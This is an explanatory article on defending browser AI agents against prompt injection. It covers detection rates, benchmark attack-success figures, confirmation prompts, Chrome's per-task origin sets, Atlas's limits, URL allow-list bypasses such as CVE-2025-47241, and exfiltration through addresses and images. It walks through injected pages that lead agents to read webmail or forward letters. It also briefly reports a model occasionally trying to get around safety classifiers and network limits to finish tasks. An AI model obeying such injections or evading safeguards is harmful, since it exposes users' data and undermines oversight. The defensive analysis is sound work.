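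Perplexity also built BrowseSafe, a detector for injected instructions in web content. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports the company's claim that BrowseSafe catches 91% of attacks, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 35% for PromptGuard-2, a smaller detector. Attacks that BrowseSafe misses can still fail, because the agent's model may refuse to follow the injected instructions.

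A detection rate also becomes outdated as attacks change. For this reason, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a newer benchmark, records the date on which a live system detected each injection. Its BrowseSafe-Adapt test uses attacks that change in response to feedback. Attackers who can test their pages on a copy of the browser would work in much the same way.

### Attack success rates in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 5 in July, contains the most detailed recent figures. The table gives the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The safeguards are "probes", which check the results of an agent's actions for injected instructions before the model responds to them.

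| Test of Opus 5 | Size | Did the attacker adapt? | Success without safeguards | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | No, the attacks were fixed | 0.2% after one attempt, 2.0% after 15 | Not tested |
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts on each | Yes, but against earlier models | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
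| Computer use | 14 scenarios | Yes, on the test scenarios themselves | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |

Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions, built the benchmark with Anthropic, other AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The testers chose competition entries that worked on many models. In the other two tests, a Gray Swan tool called Shade revised its attacks when they failed and tried again.

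In the coding test, fewer than six attempts in a thousand succeeded, but Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The share of scenarios with a successful attack is more useful to a developer whose agent does the same job every day, because an attacker needs only one page that works.

The computer-use test is too small to show much about the probes. With extended thinking off, the success rate was slightly higher with probes (0.43%) than without them (0.39%), but the difference is probably due to chance.

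The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing the same system card, that attacks on browser agents had a 0% success rate across 129 scenarios. VentureBeat's headline gave a figure of 31% before safeguards for the previous model, Opus 4.8, whose results Anthropic had published only two months earlier.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

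Even if the test was a good one, the 0% result doesn't rule out vulnerabilities. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all the situations an attacker could choose, a model that was vulnerable in 2.3% of them would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. Attackers also look for weak spots rather than choosing situations at random.

Anthropic says its adaptive tests favour the attacker in some ways. Shade could practise on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how a target has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt. This argument is reasonable for an agent that a company built for itself, but weaker for a public browser such as Comet, because an attacker can install a copy and practise in private.

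Other models did worse on Gray Swan's benchmark. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. For Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, the rate after 15 attempts was 16.5%. The benchmark covers coding, computer use and tool use, so its results are weak evidence of how these models would do in a browser.

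Other companies have published few comparable browser figures. According to VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks that arrive through connected services. Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta offered a set of 97 agent tasks.

None of these figures measures Comet or a homemade agent built on Playwright. A developer who uses Opus 5 should also check whether the probes apply, because Anthropic describes them as part of its own products.

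### When a low rate still matters

Suppose each hostile page has a chance p of misdirecting the agent. The chance that one page fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n pages all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% on the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker has a 2% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 18% in 100, and 63% in 500. At Sol's rate of 3.1%, the chance is 96% in 100 attempts.

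Independence means that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, as with repeated throws of a die. Attacks on a model don't work like this. If one hidden comment fails against a particular agent, a similar comment will probably fail too. The published results let us compare the formula with what happened:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
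|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which also reports a rate of 57.1% after 200 attempts with safeguards on.

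The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success in every row. Some scenarios seem to resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly, and an average doesn't show this difference. In an extreme case, a rate of 1% could mean that one scenario in a hundred fails every time and the other 99 never do, so repeating the attack wouldn't help the attacker. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula suggests, because their chance of success rises with repeated attempts.

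If 100,000 agents read a popular page with an injected comment and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is 200, whether or not the agents fail independently. The actual number might be close to zero or in the thousands, depending on how alike the agents are. The attacker has to write only one comment, so a success rate that looks safe to one user can still be worthwhile for a criminal.

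*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detecting attacks makes them less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate this type of attack, and that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company systems. That standard is too strict for email and company systems in general, since companies give employees mailboxes even though people fall for phishing. The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. A rate of 0.2% is acceptable for an agent that compares kettle prices in an empty browser profile, but not for one that can transfer a user's savings.

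### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also do damage on a legitimate website. Suppose Anna asks whether a shop can deliver a kettle by Friday. The shop shows delivery dates only at the end of the checkout, so the agent keeps clicking until it reaches a date, and its last click places the order. Or suppose she asks the agent to delete duplicate expense claims. It finds two claims for taxi rides on the same day at the same price and deletes one, although she took both rides.

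A detector such as BrowseSafe can't help here, because the page contains no injected instructions. Brave, which began testing its own browsing agent after publishing these attacks, therefore treats model mistakes as a separate risk from malicious pages. It also notes that the same request can produce different actions at different times, so a task that worked once may later fail.

Brave uses a second model to check whether the agent's proposed actions match the user's request. The checker doesn't receive the web page directly, which makes it harder for an injected instruction to influence both models. The checker might catch the kettle order, since Anna asked only for a date, but it would probably miss the taxi claim, because she did ask the agent to delete a claim. Brave acknowledges that an attacker may also be able to write a page that makes the first model produce text aimed at the checker.

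Agents sometimes overstep while trying to finish a task. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few attempts to get into a service illegitimately. The model made these attempts in order to complete the user's task. They occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or one in 10,000, but a busy service can produce that many completions in a short time.

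The simplest protection against mistakes is to make them reversible. An agent can be allowed to move emails to the bin but not empty it, or to save an expense claim as a draft for a person to submit. A £40 prepaid card limits what a shopping agent can spend by mistake.

### Confirmation before consequential actions

The usual defence against both agent mistakes and prompt injections is to require the user's confirmation. OpenAI already asks for it before an agent sends, buys or deletes anything. Chaikin and Sahib recommend it for sensitive tasks, regardless of what the agent has planned.

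Asking the user for confirmation could have stopped the Reddit attack at its last step. If Comet had shown the reply before posting it, a user who had asked for a summary would have had good reason to refuse. A confirmation before reading Gmail would have come earlier in the attack, but many legitimate tasks also involve reading email.

One of the Trail of Bits exploits shows why OpenAI's confirmation rule also covers web addresses that contain sensitive data. The agent put the contents of the user's mailbox into a web address and opened it, so a rule that covered only "send" and "submit" buttons would not have applied.

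A well-known weakness of confirmation is that people get used to clicking "Allow". If Anna's agent asks 30 times a day and the right answer is nearly always yes, she will stop reading the questions. Brave decided against asking for permission on each new site because, in its experience with browsers, repeated prompts with little context "train users to ignore warnings". Its agent asks only when the second model detects a mismatch with the user's request, so Anna sees no question if that model misses one.

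Fixed rules are safer for the few actions that matter most. The agent program can always require Anna's approval before a payment, a message, a public post or a permanent deletion, and allow ordinary clicks and searches without it. A typical task then needs only one or two approvals, few enough for Anna to read.

The content of the question matters as much as the number of questions. "Allow the agent to complete this site's security check?" sounds harmless, but Trail of Bits used a fake security check to steal email. "Post this reply on Reddit?", followed by the user's email address and a one-time password, would make most people stop. The agent program should build the question from the actual recipient, amount and text rather than let the model write it, because a misdirected model may describe a theft as a routine step.

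The program can still miss a purchase if a shop's button doesn't do what its label suggests. As a further check, Anna can use a card whose bank asks her to approve each payment in an app on her phone. The app shows the amount and the shop's name, which a web page can't alter.

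## Limits on which sites an agent may use: Chrome's design and simpler allow-lists

A limit on sites can stop a harmful action several steps earlier than a confirmation, which stops it just before it happens. If Anna's shopping agent can't open her webmail, instructions on a product page can't get it to copy her mail, and Anna doesn't have to answer a confirmation prompt.

Choosing which sites to allow is the hard part. A fixed list works for an agent that files expenses on the same website every week, but not for a general assistant, which needs the user's webmail to find a hotel booking but not to compare kettles. Google's design for the Gemini agent in Chrome therefore uses a new list for each task.

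### Two sets of origins for each task

Parker described the design in December 2025, about seven weeks before Google launched "auto browse", the feature that lets Gemini open websites and click on a user's behalf. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported the launch on 28 January. In the full design, Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session:

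- On **read-only** origins, the agent may read content.
- On **read-writable** origins, it may also click and type.

Suppose Anna asks an agent to find a well-reviewed kettle under £40. A review site could be read-only, but the shop would have to be read-writable so the agent could use its search box and fill a basket. The agent could then take a model number from the review site to the shop, but couldn't post anything on the review site.

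The sets also apply to frames inside a page. If a shop displays an advert from an origin outside both sets, Chrome leaves that frame out of what it sends to the model, so any instructions in the advert never reach the model.

The planner, the model that reads pages and chooses the next step, can only propose an origin. A separate "gating function" decides whether the task needs it. When the planner proposes opening a new origin, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, another Gemini model, makes this decision. It sees a description of the proposed action but not the web page, so a hostile page that misleads the planner can't directly influence the critic.

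However, the critic probably has little more than an address on which to base its decision. An attacker could register `kettle-warranty-check.example` and plant a comment on a legitimate shop's page telling the planner to go there. The name would look relevant to a model given only the information that Anna wants a kettle.

A page can't extend the sets by moving the tab to a new origin, because the critic also checks that move. Anna can give the agent more to read by sharing a page with it. Chrome's other layers include checks on each action, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, and confirmations before purchases, messages and sign-ins.

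Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable set. In August, Berschadski (2026) repeated in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task, but announced no change to the sets. Chrome may therefore still lack the separate read-only set.

### Where Chrome applies the rule

Chrome makes the check in its browser process, where a page's scripts can't switch it off. When the agent's tab is about to move to another address, the source code of Chromium (2025), in a copy from June 2026, works through these steps:

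1. If a company policy explicitly allows or blocks the address, Chrome follows the policy and skips the remaining steps.
2. A safety list can allow or block the move, depending on both the current page and the destination.
3. A move within the same origin passes.
4. Chrome checks whether the destination is sensitive, as a bank would be. If so, it asks the user, unless she has already approved that origin during the task.
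5. The move passes if the agent has already used the origin or has received an instruction from the server to use it.
6. Any other origin is new. Depending on its settings, Chrome asks Google's server, asks the user, or lets the move through.

The defaults for step 6 are loose. In the settings file from Chromium (2025), the prompt for sensitive sites is on but confirmation of new origins is off, so a new origin passes if Chrome doesn't classify it as sensitive. Chromium also has a "dark launch" setting, in which the browser queries the server about a new origin and logs the answer without enforcing it. Google can change these settings remotely, so Anna's copy of Chrome may behave differently.

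In step 5, some actions from the server come with an origin attached by default, and Chrome adds that origin to the allowed set before it carries out the action. Any judgement about whether the task needs the origin has to happen on Google's side, before the action arrives. Parker hopes people will be able to audit the system within the browser. From the source code, outsiders can check how Chrome enforces a decision, but not whether the decision was a good one.

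Chromium checks redirects as well as the first request against the allowed set of sites. According to an August 2025 comment in its code, the set also applies to navigations that a page starts itself. If the tab reaches a different origin while Chrome is still checking a click, the click fails.

But this check covers only the main page in a tab, including one that Chrome loads in advance, and not the frames and images inside the page. The check is also part of Chrome's own agent, so a developer who drives Chromium through Playwright has to build a separate limit.

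### The kettle shop asks for Anna's mail

Suppose Anna asks Gemini to compare a kettle's price at three shops while Chrome is signed in to her webmail at `mail.example`. Under the full design, the three shops enter the read-writable set. One shop is hostile, and its page includes a request for her latest order confirmation. The planner then proposes opening her webmail.

`mail.example` is in neither set, so Chrome's critic compares the proposal with Anna's request for kettle prices and should reject it. If it does, Chrome doesn't load the mailbox, and the planner has no order confirmation to copy. The critic's feedback directs the planner to find another way to do the task. After repeated refusals, the planner can hand control back to Anna.

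With the default settings in the source code, the browser's own check might let the same request through. Step 5 allows it if the server sends an instruction to open the mail with that origin attached, and step 6 allows it if the shop's page moves the tab to the mail site. The exception would be a webmail site that Chrome counts as sensitive, but Parker's examples of sensitive sites are banking and medical sites. Anna would then depend on the critic and the classifier catching the attack, or on a confirmation before the agent submits the shop's form.

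Even the full design, like egress rules, can't stop the agent from typing data it already has, such as Anna's delivery address, into the hostile shop's form.

The design has a larger weakness when the task makes Anna's mail relevant. If she says "find the kettle I bought last year and get the best price on a new one", her mail and the hostile shop can both be in the sets. The design lets data go from any origin the agent may read to any origin where it may write, so the sets no longer prevent the theft. They still keep the agent away from her bank and her employer's wiki.

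### An attacker on the same site as the victim

An attacker doesn't need their own website if they can write on one that the task requires. Suppose Anna asks for a summary of her unread mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward her latest bank letter to a stranger. The hostile message, the bank letter and the "Forward" button all have the origin `https://mail.example`. Chrome lets the agent move freely within that origin, so the limit on origins has no effect on this attack. The critic could detect that forwarding a letter doesn't help to summarise the mail, and Chrome should ask Anna before it sends a message.

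A forum has the same problem. If Anna asks for a summary of a thread, an attacker could use a comment to tell the agent to open her private messages on the forum and quote them in a public reply. The Reddit attack on Comet also ended with a public reply, although its earlier steps went through Perplexity and Gmail. Chrome's limit might have stopped those steps, but it wouldn't stop an attack on data that Reddit holds.

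Making the forum read-only would prevent the public reply, though the agent could still read the private messages and repeat them in its summary. Making a mailbox read-only would likewise prevent forwarding. Google has good reason to finish the read-only set, since many requests to summarise something need no typing.

### Atlas limited what its agent could do

OpenAI took a different approach in Atlas, the browser it released for macOS in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or open other apps or the computer's file system. On some sensitive sites, such as bank sites, it paused to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes, adds that the agent couldn't use saved passwords or autofill data.

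These limits block several routes described earlier, such as downloading a bank statement from one site and uploading it to another. But OpenAI didn't describe any check on whether a site was relevant to the task. Users could hide a site from ChatGPT with a switch in the address bar, but they had to think of doing so in advance. In the kettle attack, a signed-in Atlas agent could have opened Anna's mail and pasted the text into the shop's form without downloading a file or running any code.

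Logged-out mode was the better protection. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent then used none of the cookies already in the browser. If the kettle shop sent the agent to Anna's webmail, it would find a login page. The mode also protects against an attacker on the same site, because a logged-out agent has no private messages to quote. But the agent can't file Anna's expenses or summarise her mail unless she approves a login.

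For price comparisons, browsing while logged out is simpler and more reliable than a relevance check, because it doesn't depend on correct model output. But like an empty profile, it doesn't protect internal pages that need no login.

### An independent test of Atlas and Chrome

Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their experiments in late January and early February 2026, around the launch of auto browse. They completed their theft only on Atlas, not on Chrome with Gemini.

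Their method avoids a check on page navigation because the victim's page appears in a frame and the tab never leaves the attacker's origin. Parker's full design should hide such a frame from the model, but a version that tracks only where the agent may write might not, so the experiment points to a weakness in the simpler version. Neither the experiment nor Parker's post gives figures for how often Chrome's critic correctly refuses to open an unrelated site.

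The attack works only if the victim's site allows other sites to frame it and its cookies work inside the frame, which many banks and mail services prevent. But a hostile advert in a frame can also steal from the page around it. Google responded to the researchers' report. OpenAI declined it because it didn't include a complete prompt-injection attack, which is a weak reason when other researchers keep finding injections that work.

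### What replaced Atlas

OpenAI no longer supports Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 August 2026 as the date it was scheduled to stop working. OpenAI's reason, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, was that persuading people to change browsers was much harder than adding features to the browsers they already use.

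Its work has moved to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, an extension for Chrome, and a browser that runs on remote machines. The desktop app's browser supports downloads and extensions, which the Atlas agent wasn't allowed to use, but it limits which sites ChatGPT can use. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks before it uses a new website, unless the user has already allowed that host or chosen a more permissive setting. Users can edit the lists of allowed and blocked sites.

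This would work well against the kettle shop if Anna had never let ChatGPT use her webmail, because a request to open `mail.example` during a price comparison should look odd to her. But if she approved the site last week to find a hotel booking, the app may not ask again. Chrome's sets suit this case better because each belongs to a single task. Anna can get a similar result by removing her mail from the allowed list once the booking task is done.

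The built-in browser keeps its own cookies, separate from Chrome's. The Chrome extension works in the user's existing profile with all its logins, so a mistaken approval there can do more harm.

### A domain list that misread addresses

Developers who build their own agents usually start with a fixed list of domains. OpenAI advises them to list the domains and actions the agent needs and block everything else. A rarely used part of web addresses makes this check harder to write than it looks.

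A web address can include a username and password before the host, separated from it by an `@` sign. In `https://anna:secret@shop.example:8080/`, the host is `shop.example`. The framework Browser Use overlooked this in its `allowed_domains` option, which resulted in CVE-2025-47241. OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, gives this example for an agent that may visit only `example.com`:

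```
https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080
```

Browser Use removed the port number by keeping only the text before the first colon. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-18957* (2025) reproduces the faulty line, `domain = domain.split(':')[0]`. For this address, it returned `example.com`, which was on the list. But the browser treated `example.com` as a username and connected to port 8080 on its own machine.

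A hostile page could therefore use a link to send the agent to a service on that machine or the internal network, even when the list seemed to forbid it. Researchers at ARIMLABS.AI found the flaw by reading the source code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions before 0.1.45 as affected in its own *CVE-2025-47241* (2025).

INCIBE lists a severity of 4.0 out of 10, while Positive Technologies rates the flaw 9.3. The real severity depends on what the agent's machine can reach. An attacker gains little in a container with no other services and strict limits on outbound traffic, but the higher score is more accurate for a developer's laptop with an unprotected database page.

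Other shortcuts fail in similar ways:

| Check for `example.com` | Address that passes | Where Chromium goes |
|---|---|---|
| The address starts with `https://example.com` | `https://example.com.attacker.example/` | `example.com.attacker.example` |
| The host ends with `example.com` | `https://notexample.com/` | `notexample.com` |
| Python finds a host that ends with `.example.com` | `https://attacker.example\.example.com/` | `attacker.example` |

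The last row works because Chromium treats a backslash in a web address as a slash and Python doesn't, so the two programs disagree about where the host ends. A safer check parses the address properly, compares the whole host and refuses anything unusual:

```python
from urllib.parse import urlsplit

ALLOWED = {"kettles.example", "pots.example"}

def permitted(address):
    parts = urlsplit(address)
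    return (
        parts.scheme == "https"
        and parts.username is None
        and parts.port in (None, 443)
        and parts.hostname in ALLOWED
    )
```

Subdomains need their own entries. A wildcard such as `*.example.com` is convenient, but on some services any customer can create a subdomain.

### Redirects

A redirect can bypass a correct check of the first address, as in the Trail of Bits attacks on Comet. Attackers can often start from a permitted site, because many legitimate sites have a page that forwards visitors, for example to count clicks on outgoing links. If `kettles.example/go?to=` forwards to any address, an attacker can add their own site's address to the end and get a link that starts with a permitted host.

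Developers who use Playwright can easily overlook redirects. Playwright's `route` method lets a program inspect and block requests, but it runs the program's check only on the first address in a chain of redirects. The program should therefore check the page's address again after it loads, before the model sees a screenshot. This keeps a forbidden page's content from the model, but the browser has already sent the request by then. A proxy outside the browser can refuse the connection to a forbidden host at each step of the chain.

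### Data in web addresses

An allow-list that includes the hostile kettle shop can't stop the agent from sending it private data in a web address, such as `https://kettles.example/offer?code=493817`.

Chrome also has a fixed check that, according to Parker, restricts addresses the model writes to "known, public URLs". An address the model has built from Anna's mail shouldn't pass, even if its host is in the permitted set. This is a good rule for homemade agents to copy. A developer can let the agent follow links found on a permitted page but refuse addresses that the model has composed or altered. The agent can still use a shop's search box, but it can also type private data there.

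The rule makes theft harder but can't prevent it entirely, because the agent's choice of pages can carry information. Suppose the shop has 1,000 public pages numbered from 000 to 999. An agent that opens page 493 and then page 817 has given the shop a six-digit code using only ordinary addresses. The model would have to follow more complicated instructions than a request to open one address. Stealing a whole mailbox this way would be slow, but a one-time password is short enough to send in a few page visits.

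Image requests can also leak data. If the agent posts a message on a permitted forum, and the message includes an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends with private text, the browser may send that text to the server as soon as it displays the post. A check on page navigation doesn't cover the image request, but a proxy that allows only the listed hosts will block it.

### Permitted sites that host anyone's content

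A domain shows who runs a website, but someone else often wrote the pages on it. If Anna's agent needs her company's expenses policy from a document-sharing service, allowing that service's domain also allows every document that strangers share there. A stranger's document can contain instructions for the agent, and a form on the same service can collect whatever the agent submits. Code-hosting sites, online marketplaces and cloud storage have the same weakness.

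The developer could permit only certain paths, such as `docs.example/company/policy`. This is worth doing where the service has stable addresses, but many services use random identifiers that don't show who owns a document. A separate account for the agent is more reliable, because if that account can open only the expenses policy, a stranger's instructions can't make the agent open the salary list.

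Developers can also imitate Chrome's read-only set. With Playwright's `route` method, the program can block every non-GET request to the document service. GET is the method browsers normally use to fetch pages, so this stops most forms, comments and uploads. The program should also set `service_workers="block"`, since a site's background worker can otherwise make requests that bypass the check, and it needs a separate handler for WebSocket messages. Some sites use other methods even to display a page, so the developer has to test the rule on each site. GET requests can still carry data in their addresses, so the rule for addresses that the model writes should also apply here.
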